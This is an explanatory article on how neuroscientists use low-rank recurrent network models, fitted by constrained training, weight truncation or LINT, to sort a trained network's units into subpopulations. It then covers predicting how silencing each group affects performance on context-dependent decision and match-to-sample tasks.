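# Predicting the effects of silencing groups of units in trained recurrent networks with low-rank models

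## What is predicted, and the models that make the prediction

A recurrent neural network is an artificial network whose units feed their output back to one another, so its activity at any moment depends on its activity just before. Neuroscientists train such networks on the tasks they set laboratory animals, because the trained networks develop activity similar to recordings from the brain and because they can inspect every connection, which they cannot do in a brain. But a network of 512 units has 262,144 connection weights, and reading them gives little idea of which units matter for what.

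An experimenter may want to predict which groups of units in a trained network can be silenced without harm and which are needed for the task. Testing every group is infeasible, since 512 units form about 10^154 different groups. Instead, the experimenter can approximate the trained network with a much simpler low-rank model, sort the units into a few subpopulations, and calculate from the model how silencing each subpopulation should affect performance.

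Silencing, also called inactivation, ablation or lesion, means removing the output of chosen units while the network runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) compares two forms. Zero silencing sets a unit's output to zero, so the unit no longer contributes to the recurrent dynamics or the readout. Clamped silencing holds the output at its average over time, so the rest of the network still receives the unit's average output but none of its variation.

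### The network equation

The networks in question are rate networks: each unit sends out a continuously varying number, where a real neuron sends discrete spikes. Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023), in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, count this among the biological constraints that the models lack. In the form that Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (2022), use, the activation $x_i$ of unit $i$ follows

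$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_{s=1}^{N_{in}} I_i^{(s)} u_s(t) + \eta_i(t)$$

The first term on the right is a leak, which pulls the activation back to zero with time constant $\tau$. The second is the recurrent input. Each of the $N$ units has an output $\phi(x_j) = \tanh(x_j)$, which always lies between −1 and 1, and the weight $J_{ij}$ gives the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The third term brings in $N_{in}$ outside signals $u_s(t)$, each through its own input vector $I^{(s)}$, and the last is noise. A linear readout then turns the activity of all the units into one answer:

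$$z(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi(x_i(t))$$

Training adjusts the weights until the output $z(t)$ is close to the target. It uses backpropagation through time, which traces the output error back through earlier time steps.

Zero silencing of unit $k$ replaces $\phi(x_k)$ with 0 in both sums. The unit still receives input, but its activation no longer affects anything. Because tanh ranges from −1 to 1, zero is the middle of a unit's range rather than its minimum, so zero silencing is not quite equivalent to stopping a neuron from firing.

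### Two tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In the context-dependent decision task, the network receives two noisy signals, A and B, each varying around a positive or negative mean, and two cue inputs, one of which is on in each trial. The correct output is the sign of the cued signal's mean, regardless of the other signal. If A is positive on average and B is negative, the correct output is positive under cue A and negative under cue B, even though the signals are the same. Macaques have done a version of this task with moving coloured dots, in which a cue told them whether to report the motion or the colour.

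The delayed match-to-sample task presents two stimuli separated by a delay, each from category A or B. The output should be positive if the categories match and negative if they differ. Because the correct response to B is positive after B but negative after A, the network has to retain information about the first stimulus during the delay and use it to change its response to the second.

In both tasks, the same momentary signal can require opposite responses, depending on something else. Damage can also be partial in both tasks. A network could lose the ability to respond correctly under cue A but keep it under cue B, which an experimenter will see by scoring the two contexts separately.

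### Low-rank connectivity

A full-rank network is one whose training put no constraint on the rank of its connection matrix $J$. In a low-rank network the matrix is a sum of $R$ outer products, with $R$ much smaller than $N$:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(r)} n_j^{(r)}$$

The vectors $m^{(r)}$ and $n^{(r)}$ are the connectivity vectors. With 512 units and $R = 1$, 1,024 numbers determine the whole matrix. For example, if three units have $m = (1, 2, -1)$ and $n = (3, 0, 3)$, the rows of $J$ are $(1, 0, 1)$, $(2, 0, 2)$ and $(-1, 0, -1)$, so every row is a multiple of $n$ and every column is a multiple of $m$. The second unit receives more recurrent input than the others, but its entry in $n$ is zero, so it sends none to any unit. Silencing it therefore cannot affect the other two units and could matter only through the readout.

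The gain in simplicity comes from what this structure does to the recurrent input. Putting the low-rank form of $J$ into the network equation gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(r)} \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j^{(r)} \phi(x_j) \right)$$

The quantity in parentheses is a single number, the same for every unit $i$. Whatever the 512 outputs happen to be, they reach the rest of the network only through $R$ such numbers. So $n$ reads activity out of the units, and $m$ writes the result back. Seen as a vector over all the units, the recurrent input is always a combination of the $R$ vectors $m$, and the outside input is always a combination of the $N_{in}$ input vectors. Nothing except noise pushes the network in any other direction. If the activity starts with a component elsewhere, the leak shrinks it, to less than 1% of its size after five time constants.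 What remains is

$$x_i(t) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \kappa_r(t)\, m_i^{(r)} + \sum_{s=1}^{N_{in}} v_s(t)\, I_i^{(s)}$$

where $v_s$ is a smoothed copy of the input signal $u_s$. The activity lies in a space of at most $R + N_{in}$ dimensions. For a rank-one network on the context-dependent decision task, with two signals and two cues, that makes five dimensions in place of 512.

The coefficients $\kappa_r$ are the latent variables. Each is the strength of network activity along one vector $m$, and a rank-$R$ network has $R$ of them. In the toy case, $\kappa = 0.5$ means that the recurrent part of the three activations is $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$. In the context-dependent decision task the single latent variable turns out to be the running total of evidence for one answer or the other; Valente and colleagues had not specified that activity along $m$ should encode the choice, but found it there. The latent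 variables obey an equation of their own, which Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, derive:

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j^{(r)} \phi(x_j)$$

It holds for a low-rank network of any finite size, whatever the entries of the vectors. It becomes approximate only later, when statistics of subpopulations replace the sum over individual units.

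*Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) shows that activity in these networks stays low-dimensional when the random inputs are low-dimensional, but can become high-dimensional when they are not. Low rank therefore guarantees a small number of channels for recurrent feedback, but not that the recorded activity will be low-dimensional.

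### Loadings, subpopulations and gain

Each unit has one entry in every connectivity vector and every input vector. These $2R + N_{in}$ numbers, called its loadings, are the unit's coordinates in connectivity space, so the whole network is a cloud of $N$ points. In a rank-one network trained on the context-dependent decision task, each unit has six loadings, one each for $m$, $n$, the two signals and the two cues. A unit with a large loading on cue A and a small one on cue B receives strong input from the cues when the network must report signal A, and little when it must report signal B. The unit's readout weight can be added as a further coordinate.

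A subpopulation is a part of that cloud whose points come from a single Gaussian distribution, with its own mean and covariances between the loadings. Beiran and colleagues define the full network as a mixture of such Gaussians, in which a unit belongs to subpopulation $p$ with probability $\alpha_p$. The covariances matter as much as the means but are easy to miss. For example, a rank-one network with no outside input could have two subpopulations of equal size, in which all the loadings average zero and have the same spread, but the covariance between $m$ and $n$ is +3 in the first and −3 in the second. Separate histograms of the $m$ and $n$ loadings would not distinguish the two groups, but a plot of $n$ against $m$ would show two clouds tilted in opposite directions. Units in the first subpopulation tend to sustain activity along $m$ by feeding it back with the same sign, while units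 in the second tend to oppose it.

Gain is the local slope of a unit's response function, and for tanh it equals $1 - \tanh^2(x)$. At $x = 0$ the gain is 1, so increasing the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. At $x = 2$ the gain is about 0.07, and the same increase raises the output by only about 0.006. The unit is then saturated, meaning that its output is large but barely changes with its input. A context cue can saturate the units that load heavily on it and leave others on the steep part of the curve, so different units pass signals on in each context even though the wiring is the same. In the theory, the calculation of silencing effects starts by multiplying each subpopulation's covariances by its average gain.

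Clamped silencing of a saturated unit changes very little, because the unit's output was already nearly constant. Zero silencing removes that constant output, which can shift the operating point of every downstream unit.

### Where the approach came from

In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017; published in *Neuron* in 2018), Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic noted that several older methods of designing networks, developed independently, all used low-rank matrices. In Hopfield's memory networks of 1982, each stored item adds a rank-one term. Echo-state networks and FORCE learning leave the recurrent weights random and learn a readout that feeds back into the network, and each feedback loop is equivalent to adding a rank-one term. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks with a known low-rank part added to a random part. They designed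 the low-rank part directly, without training, for four tasks, the last of which was context-dependent integration of evidence.

Those networks had a single statistical population. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the Roles of Dimensionality and Cell Classes in Neural Computations*, introduced the mixture of Gaussians, trained such networks, and looked for the lowest rank and fewest classes of unit that each task needs. Beiran and colleagues then developed the general theory, in which rank sets the number of latent variables, and the number and arrangement of subpopulations determine the dynamics those variables can have. A network with a single population centred on zero can have at most one pair of stable resting states, however high its rank. With enough subpopulations, a rank-$R$ network can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system.

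Predictions about silencing first appeared in *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations* (Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract includes task-specific predictions for inactivation experiments. *Nature Neuroscience* published the study in 2022. Of its five tasks, only the context-dependent decision and delayed match-to-sample tasks produced networks with distinct groups of units. A commentary on the study, *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics* (Márton, Zhou and Rajan, 2022), explains why some tasks need separate groups. In a fully mixed population an input modulates all the dynamics in unison, whereas separate groups can respond differently to the same cue. Also in 2022, Valente and colleagues extended the approach to full-rank networks with LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories), which fits a low-rank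 network to another network's recorded activity.

Ostojic is an author of all these papers except the commentary, and most of the other authors appear on more than one, so the core results come from one group of collaborators. The models are used more widely. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of research on neural populations, treats low-rank networks as a standard tool. It points out that the rank of the connectivity constrains the dimensionality in advance, so the dimensionality does not have to be discovered from recordings. This constraint makes advance prediction possible.

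### Prediction in advance and explanation afterwards

A prediction specifies the group of units to be silenced and the expected damage while the network is still intact, so the result can contradict it. Suppose an experimenter instead silences a group, sees that the network fails under cue A, and then concludes that the group handles context A. This conclusion may be correct, but the result could not have contradicted it, because the conclusion was based on that result.

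In the example of the two tilted clouds, each subpopulation holds half the units, so the overall overlap between $m$ and $n$ (their product averaged over all the units) is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. Activity along $m$ does not sustain itself, and $\kappa$ returns to zero after any disturbance. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic showed that a rank-one network whose random part is weak has two self-sustaining states when this overlap exceeds one. Silencing the second subpopulation leaves an overlap of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the network should settle into one of two states and stay there. Silencing the first leaves −1.5, so $\kappa$ should return to zero faster than before. Silencing half the units at random leaves the overlap near zero and should change almost nothing. All three cases silence the same number of units, and each prediction uses only the loadings.

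Predictions about silencing differ in how much they specify in advance. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* tests whether fast rhythms depend on units with short time constants. It ranks the units by time constant, silences them in steps of 10% of the population from either end of the ranking, and compares the loss with that from silencing random subsets of the same size. The ranking alone specifies which units should matter, but not how much. Valente and colleagues obtain a fuller prediction by first running the experiment in the fitted rank-one model. They silence each subpopulation there, note in which context performance drops, and then silence the corresponding units in the full-rank network, which is possible because the units of the two networks match one to one.

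Some predictions are also much easier to satisfy than others. Silencing a large enough part of any network will hurt its performance, so predicting only that performance will fall is a weak test of a model. A stricter test is to predict that silencing a particular group will reduce accuracy to chance under cue A, that accuracy will stay high under cue B, and that silencing a random group of the same size will do little harm, because each of these three predictions can fail separately.

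## Obtaining a low-rank model of the trained network

An experimenter can obtain a low-rank model by training a network on the task with its rank constrained from the start, truncating the weight changes that a full-rank network acquired in training, or fitting a low-rank network to a full-rank network's activity. The choice depends mainly on whether the experimenter wants to explain a particular full-rank network, because predicting the effects of silencing in that network requires identifying particular units in it.

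### Training with the rank constrained

In constrained training, backpropagation adjusts the vectors $m$ and $n$ instead of the individual weights, so the rank cannot exceed the chosen $R$. To find how large $R$ must be, Dubreuil and colleagues trained ten networks at each rank from 1 to 5 for each task, each from a different random start, and compared performance across ranks. Several starts are necessary because training can fail by chance even when the rank is sufficient.

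Valente and colleagues used a similar rule, raising the rank until a network passed 95% accuracy. Rank 1 was enough for the context-dependent decision task and for a simpler task with one noisy signal and no cues. Delayed match-to-sample needed rank 2, as did a working-memory task in which the network outputs the difference between two values presented half a second apart. To get the match-to-sample networks to train, Valente and colleagues started them from the decomposed weights of a full-rank network that had already learned the task, and trained them first on delays of up to 700 milliseconds, then 1,000, then 4,000.

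This approach is the right one for studying what a task requires. The equation for the latent variables holds exactly in the resulting network, and the experimenter can test predictions by silencing units in that same network. But unit 17 in this network has no particular relation to unit 17 in a separately trained full-rank network, so the model cannot be used to identify which units to silence there.

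The lowest rank that passes an accuracy threshold may also be too low for other purposes. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) attributes both precise performance and performance under new conditions to high-rank connectivity. An accuracy score on the training task might not measure either.

### Truncating the learned weights

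Truncation starts from a full-rank network that has already learned the task. If $J_0$ is its connection matrix before training and $J$ the matrix afterwards, the learned change is $\Delta J = J - J_0$. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of outer products in descending order of size:

$$\Delta J = \sum_{r=1}^{N} s_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_N \ge 0$$

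Each $u_r$ and $v_r$ is a vector of length one, and the singular value $s_r$ gives the size of the term. The experimenter keeps only the first $R$ terms, adds $J_0$ back and checks whether the network still performs the task. The calculation takes seconds and needs no further training, but it requires a saved copy of the initial weights.

A small number of terms is likely to be enough. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2020) found that the changes training makes to recurrent weights are approximately low-rank, even if the final weight matrix has full rank. In the flip-flop task, a network must remember the latest pulse on each of two input channels. After a network was trained on this task from zero initial connectivity, its recurrent weight matrix had two singular values much larger than the others. The changes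 were also approximately low-rank in a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative.

Dubreuil and colleagues applied truncation to 100 full-rank networks per task with initial weights of variance $1/N$, and to another 100 per task with weaker initial weights, of variance $0.1/N$. They measured how well the networks performed at each truncated rank. In a resampling test, they also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the loadings of the truncated change and drew new networks from it. The resampled networks came closer to the originals when the initial weights were weak.

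The reason is that strong initial weights leave the learned change correlated with the particular random matrix $J_0$. Truncation preserves this correlation because every unit keeps its place in both matrices, but resampling gives the units new loadings and destroys it. Performance then falls even in tasks where subpopulations may be irrelevant, and an experimenter who overlooked the correlation could mistake this drop for evidence of subpopulations.

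Strong initial weights cause a second difficulty. The sum of $J_0$ and a truncated $\Delta J$ is still a full-rank matrix, so $R$ numbers no longer determine the recurrent input. Ignoring $J_0$ is safe only if it is weak, but weak initial weights can make a task harder to learn. Dubreuil and colleagues excluded 49 of their 100 weakly initialised match-to-sample networks because they had not reached 95% accuracy after training.

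### Fitting the network's activity with LINT

LINT needs only a network's inputs and activity, with no access to its weights. It looks for the low-rank network whose units behave most like the recorded ones, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\phi\big(x_i^{(c)}(t)\big) - \phi\big(\hat{x}_i^{(c)}(t)\big)\right)^2$$

where $x_i^{(c)}(t)$ is the activation of unit $i$ at time step $t$ in trial or condition $c$, and $\hat{x}_i^{(c)}(t)$ is the activation of the corresponding unit in the model. For full-rank networks trained on a task, the procedure is as follows:

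1. Run the trained network on 800 trials and record the activation of every unit.
2. Create a low-rank network with the same number of units and random connectivity and input vectors.
3. Give it the same inputs, calculate the loss, and adjust $m$, $n$ and the input vectors by backpropagation, for 500 passes through the trials.
4. Compare the two networks on 800 new trials.
5. Attach the original network's readout weights to the model and measure its accuracy on the task.
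6. Repeat at higher ranks until the fit and the accuracy stop improving.

Many different pairs of $m$ and $n$ produce the same matrix, so a final decomposition makes the vectors unique apart from their signs. The measure of fit is $R^2$, one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the recorded activity. The loss does not use the task's correct answers, so the accuracy in step 5 is a separate check. A model could match most of the activity and still miss the small part that encodes the decision.

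Valente and colleagues found that rank-1 models accurately reproduced the activity of full-rank networks trained on the context-dependent decision task, and also performed the task. Higher ranks improved the fit only marginally. For delayed match-to-sample, rank 2 was sufficient. In one match-to-sample network that they examined closely, activity moved between four stable states, which together store the first stimulus and signal the answer, and the fitted rank-2 model had the same four states.

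Truncation needed rank 4 or 5 to come as close as LINT on the context-dependent task, and much higher ranks under some other training settings. This comparison is somewhat unfair to truncation, because Valente and colleagues truncated the whole matrix $J$, including its random initial part, whereas Dubreuil and colleagues truncated only the learned change. But truncation also has a real disadvantage, because singular value decomposition orders the terms by the size of their weights, and a large term has little effect if activity rarely runs along its $v$. LINT adjusts its vectors according to the activity they produce. It also kept working when Valente and colleagues increased the initial weights, while truncation got worse.

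The ranks are low partly because, as Valente and colleagues point out, both tasks lend themselves to low-dimensional solutions. They also tried a harder task, the K-back task, in which the network receives a series of pulses, each +1 or −1, and must report the $K$-th last. For $K$ from 2 to 6, a model of rank $K$ reproduced the full-rank networks. The required rank therefore grew in proportion to the number of items in memory, although each additional item doubles the number of possible sequences.

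### How well LINT recovers known connectivity

A good match in activity does not guarantee that LINT has recovered the connectivity. To test whether it does, Valente and colleagues applied LINT to low-rank networks of 512 units with known connectivity vectors and compared the inferred weights with the true ones.

| Task | Rank | Connectivity correlation | Effective connectivity correlation | Trajectory R² |
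|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Simple decision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The weights themselves correlate only moderately, between 0.39 and 0.57. Valente and colleagues explain this by separating the part of the connectivity that affects the dynamics from the part that does not. In the theory for large networks with Gaussian loadings, the vector $n$ matters only through its overlaps with the vectors $m$ and the input vectors. Any component of $n$ at right angles to all of them has no influence. Removing that component leaves the effective connectivity:

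$$J^{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m^{(r)} \big(n_{\parallel}^{(r)}\big)^{\top}$$

where $n_{\parallel}^{(r)}$ is the projection of $n^{(r)}$ onto the space that the $m$ vectors and input vectors span. On this measure the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.99 for the context-dependent task. For match-to-sample it rises only from 0.39 to 0.63, even though the trajectory fit there, at 0.98, is the best of the four. So the quality of the fit is a poor guide to how much of the connectivity LINT has recovered.

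Effective connectivity also describes only the intact network. In the three-unit network with $m = (1, 2, -1)$ and $n = (3, 0, 3)$, the overlap of the two vectors is $3 + 0 - 3 = 0$, so the effective connectivity is zero, although six of the nine weights are nonzero. This is correct for the intact network because, without outside input, the first and third units send out $\tanh(\kappa)$ and $-\tanh(\kappa)$, which cancel, and the latent variable $\kappa$ decays as if there were no connections. If an experimenter silences the third unit, nothing cancels the first unit's output, and $\kappa$ receives feedback of $\tanh(\kappa)$. This feedback nearly offsets the leak when $\kappa$ is small, so the activity persists far longer. A model with the correct effective connectivity and the wrong $n$ would miss this change.

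Silencing a unit removes its entry in $n$ from the feedback, and individual entries in $n$ are the least reliable part of what LINT recovers. Predictions for large groups are more reliable than predictions for single units because they depend on averages over many entries, where independent errors tend to cancel.

### Matching the units of the model to those of the network

To test a prediction in the original network, the experimenter has to know which of its units correspond to the ones silenced in the model. LINT provides this match because its loss function compares each unit in the model with the same-numbered unit in the original network. The silencing test by Valente and colleagues relied on this match. Truncation also preserves it, since it changes only the weights. Constrained training from a random start provides no match. A low-rank network initialised from a full-rank one inherits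 its numbering, but further training may give the units different roles.

The match is less useful if the experimenter has recorded only some of the units. Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one models to random subsets of the units in a full-rank network trained on the context-dependent task. The fits remained good down to 1% of the units, and they degraded less than fits with no constraint on the rank. In a network of 512, that is about five units. Such a model can capture the latent variable, but it has loadings for only those five units, so it can't be used to choose among the other 507. Silencing one of the five also removes about a fifth of the model's feedback, while silencing the corresponding unit in the full network removes only about one part in 512. To predict the effects of silencing, the experimenter should therefore record every unit, which is easy in an artificial network.

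A model can also fit well overall but describe some units badly. When Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one models to recordings from the frontal cortex of two macaques, the models reached $R^2$ values of 0.66 and 0.57 on held-out conditions. In the first animal, 14 of the 727 neurons had an $R^2$ below −1, so the model predicted them much worse than using each neuron's average would have. All 14 fired at low rates and so contributed little to the overall score. Before silencing a group, an experimenter can check the fit of each unit in it.

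### Newer fitting methods

Methods published since LINT can handle noisier data and make the latent variables easier to interpret, but they have been evaluated mainly on how well they recover activity and dynamics, not by silencing units.

LINT's model is deterministic during fitting, so only the inputs and the dynamics can account for fluctuations in the data. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the latent variables. It fits the model with variational sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates many candidate trajectories of the latent variables in parallel. At each time step, the method duplicates the candidates that agree well with the data, drops those that agree badly, and advances the remaining candidates using both the model and the next observation. Training then adjusts the low-rank network to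 make the data more probable.

Allowing for noise when fitting the model can greatly reduce the number of latent variables it needs. On a minute of EEG from 64 channels, the best previous method used 16 latent variables and 17,952 trainable parameters. Pals and colleagues matched its accuracy with 3 latent variables and 3,920 parameters. Their method can keep model units matched to recorded neurons, so in principle it could be used to predict the effects of silencing. The gain is probably largest for brain recordings, because in an artificial network the experimenter can avoid much of the difficulty by switching the noise off or averaging over many runs.

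Pals and colleagues also give a method for finding every resting state of a low-rank network exactly, if the response function is made of straight segments instead of the smooth tanh. If each unit has one threshold, a network of 512 units has $2^{512}$ combinations of units above and below threshold, but without inputs a rank-one network can reach at most 513 of them and a rank-two network at most 131,329. Silencing units does not raise the rank, so the same method would work on a model with silenced units and could list the states in which it might settle.

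*A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the latent variables of an ordinary low-rank fit are mixtures, and any invertible recombination of them fits equally well. Its method, FacRNN, penalises statistical dependence between groups of latent variables but lets variables within a group interact. The method was tested on 20 simulated neurons driven by two independent three-dimensional systems. All the methods compared, including LINT, reconstructed the activity about equally well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. On a measure of dependence between the two groups, FacRNN scored 0.13 and an ordinary low-rank network scored 0.86, where the true value was about 0.1.

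FacRNN divides the connection matrix into one part for each group of latent variables, and Li and colleagues call these parts sub-circuits. A single unit can have large loadings in several sub-circuits, so they are not subpopulations of units. Silencing such a unit would affect all of those sub-circuits. An experimenter would still have to sort the units into groups before predicting the effect of silencing a group.

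*Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) infers a probability distribution over loadings instead of a single connection matrix. Its method, Connector, starts from a fit by LINT or by the method of Pals and colleagues and treats the fitted units as samples from a larger population. It can then generate new networks of any size with the same latent dynamics. The new units have no counterparts in the original network, so an experimenter would have to return to the initial fit to silence particular units.

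According to the analysis behind Connector, the distribution of $m$ and the input loadings can be recovered from activity, up to a recombination of the latent variables, given enough neurons and sufficiently varied inputs. If the input is constant, a change in the loadings on $m$, the input or any constant bias can be offset by changes in the others, so it helps to vary the inputs during recording. In a very large network, $n$ affects the dynamics only through its average among units with the same other loadings. The spread around that average cannot be inferred from the activity, so Kim and colleagues set it by hand. They suggest that data from causal perturbations, such as silencing, could help to determine it, but leave this to future work.

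## Sorting the units into subpopulations

A low-rank model gives each unit a list of loadings. The kind of silencing prediction the model can make depends on whether the units form one statistical group or several. Dubreuil and colleagues tested whether the distribution of loadings departs from a single Gaussian, fitted mixtures with increasing numbers of Gaussians, and built new networks from each mixture to find the smallest number of subpopulations with which a network can still perform the task.

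### Testing the cloud for structure

Each unit has seven coordinates, including its readout weight, both in a rank-one network for the context-dependent decision task and in a rank-two match-to-sample network. Plotting every pair of coordinates takes 21 plots, which can be misleading. Groups overlap around the origin if they differ only in a covariance, and some structure involves three or more coordinates at once.

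Dubreuil and colleagues therefore used a statistical test called ePAIRS (elliptical Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity). It treats each unit's coordinates as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between the arrows of units $i$ and $j$:

$$\theta_{ij} = \arccos\left(\frac{c_i \cdot c_j}{|c_i|\,|c_j|}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the list of coordinates of unit $i$. For every unit, the test finds the nearest neighbours by angle and records how far away they are. It then does the same for points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. If the units form groups with preferred directions, their neighbours will be closer than in the Gaussian. The test is two-sided, so it also detects arrows that are more evenly spaced than chance would produce. Matching the covariance is important because a single Gaussian cloud can be elongated simply because two loadings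 correlate, and a comparison with a round cloud would mistake this for grouping.

Dubreuil and colleagues applied ePAIRS to 100 low-rank networks per task, each with 512 units. They also applied it to 100 full-rank networks per task, using each unit's selectivity (how its activity depends on the task variables) instead of its loadings. The context-dependent and match-to-sample networks showed non-Gaussian structure. Dubreuil and colleagues reported effect sizes as well as p-values, which is useful because with 512 units even a slight departure from a Gaussian can be statistically significant.

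A positive result shows that one Gaussian does not describe the cloud. It does not give the number of groups or show that the task depends on them.

### Fitting a mixture of Gaussians

A mixture with $P$ subpopulations gives the loadings $c$ the probability density

$$p(c) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \alpha_p\, \mathcal{N}(c;\, \mu_p, \Sigma_p)$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the share of units in subpopulation $p$, $\mu_p$ holds its mean loadings and $\Sigma_p$ its covariances. In seven dimensions each Gaussian has 7 means and 28 distinct variances and covariances. A mixture of two therefore has 71 parameters, including one for the relative size of the groups, while the 512 units have 3,584 loadings.

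The fitting procedure calculates the probability that each unit belongs to each Gaussian, then re-estimates the Gaussians using those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the values converge.

Some units will remain ambiguous. If both loadings have a variance of 4 in the earlier example of two equal groups, whose covariances between $m$ and $n$ are +3 and −3, the log odds that a unit belongs to the positive group are about $0.86\,mn$. A unit with $m = n = 2$ belongs there with a probability of 97%, but for a unit with $m = n = 0.5$ the probability is only 55%. The product $mn$ is also the unit's contribution to the overlap between the two vectors, so the most ambiguous units in this example contribute least to the overlap.

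Assigning every unit to its more likely group introduces a small bias. The positive group loses all its units with a negative product, and the covariance among those that remain is about 3.3 instead of 3. Statistics calculated from each group's assigned members will therefore slightly exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Adding another Gaussian can always improve the fit to the loadings, so the fit alone cannot determine how many to use. Criteria that penalise extra parameters help, but they measure how well the mixture describes the loadings, while the experimenter wants to know how many groups the task requires.

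### The resampling test

The resampling test answers this by measuring task performance. Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, set out the steps, which they adopted from Dubreuil and colleagues:

1. Cluster the units into $P$ groups according to their loadings.
2. Calculate the means and covariances of the loadings within each group.
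3. Draw new loadings for each group from a Gaussian with those means and covariances, and combine the groups into one network.
4. Run the new network on the task and measure its accuracy.
5. Increase $P$ until the resampled networks perform about as well as the trained one.

Resampling keeps the size of each group and the average relations among its loadings. For example, if units with a large $n$ in one group tend to have a large loading on signal A, the resampled units will too. Resampling destroys the identity of individual units, any fine adjustment of one unit to another, and any shape in the cloud that a Gaussian cannot capture. If the resampled network still performs the task, the group statistics are enough to perform it.

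When $P$ is too small, resampling also erases the differences between groups. In the example above, a single Gaussian fitted to both groups has no covariance between $m$ and $n$. If a cue saturates the negative group, the overlap rises to about 1.5 in the original network but stays near zero in a network resampled from that Gaussian.

A resampled network can also fail by chance. Suppose $m$ and $n$ are drawn from a single Gaussian, each with a variance of 4, and their covariance is 1.5. Across random draws of 512 units, the overlap has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so it will occasionally fall below 1, the value required for self-sustaining activity. With 4,096 units, the standard deviation drops to about 0.07. Dubreuil and colleagues made ten draws for each comparison.

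For the match-to-sample task, they also retrained the fitted distribution before drawing from it, adjusting the statistics of the Gaussians rather than the loadings of individual units. This makes the test more lenient, because it shows what a given number of subpopulations can achieve after tuning. The tuned groups may differ somewhat from those in the trained network, so an experimenter who wants to silence units in that network should take the groups from its own loadings.

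### Which tasks need more than one subpopulation

Dubreuil and colleagues studied five tasks. *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations* (Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2019) had already listed the minimum rank and number of subpopulations for four of them. The fifth is a multisensory decision task, in which two signals provide evidence for the same choice.

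| Task | Minimum rank | Minimum number of subpopulations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple decision | 1 | 1 |
| Multisensory decision | 1 | 1 |
| Working memory | 2 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 2 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 2 |

All four combinations of one or two latent variables with one or two subpopulations occur. For example, working memory needs two latent variables and one subpopulation, while the context-dependent task needs one latent variable and two subpopulations. This fits the theory of Beiran and colleagues, in which rank and the number of subpopulations can be set independently.

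According to Valente (2022), a summary of the research on low-rank networks, the two tasks that need several groups both require a flexible mapping from input to output. The networks achieve this by lowering the gain of one group and not the other. The multisensory task also has two signals, but one group is enough because the network never has to ignore either of them.

A network with more latent variables might not need separate groups. Dubreuil and colleagues tested this by training networks of rank higher than 1 on the context-dependent task, fitting one or two Gaussians to their loadings, and retraining the fitted distributions to make the resampled networks perform as well as possible. The single-population networks still did not reach good accuracy. Because the distributions had been retrained, this is stronger evidence that the task requires separate groups than a failure of plain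 resampling would have been.

For the match-to-sample task, Dubreuil and colleagues reported one group of 3,050 units (74%) and another of 1,046 (26%). The total of 4,096 units is eight times the standard network size of 512, so the counts do not describe a single standard network. Stimulus A specifically changes the gain of the larger group.

An experimenter cannot tell how many groups a network has from its low-dimensional activity alone, and has to examine the units themselves. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity*, a 2026 commentary in *Neuron*, describes circuit models by Pezon and colleagues that generate low-dimensional dynamics whether the selectivity of their units is ordered, fully random or somewhere in between.

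### Why the number of subpopulations matters for silencing

With one subpopulation, the units are statistically interchangeable, so if the experimenter chooses units at random, only the number silenced should matter. Suppose a rank-one network with a single subpopulation has an overlap of 1.5 between $m$ and $n$. Silencing a random 20% of the units reduces the overlap to 1.2, which is still enough for the network to sustain its activity, but silencing 40% reduces it to 0.9, which is too low. The model predicts that the network can no longer sustain its activity once the experimenter has silenced about a third of the units at random.

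This holds only for groups chosen without regard to the units' loadings. Even within one Gaussian, some units have much larger products $mn$ than others, and silencing those would do more damage than silencing the same number at random.

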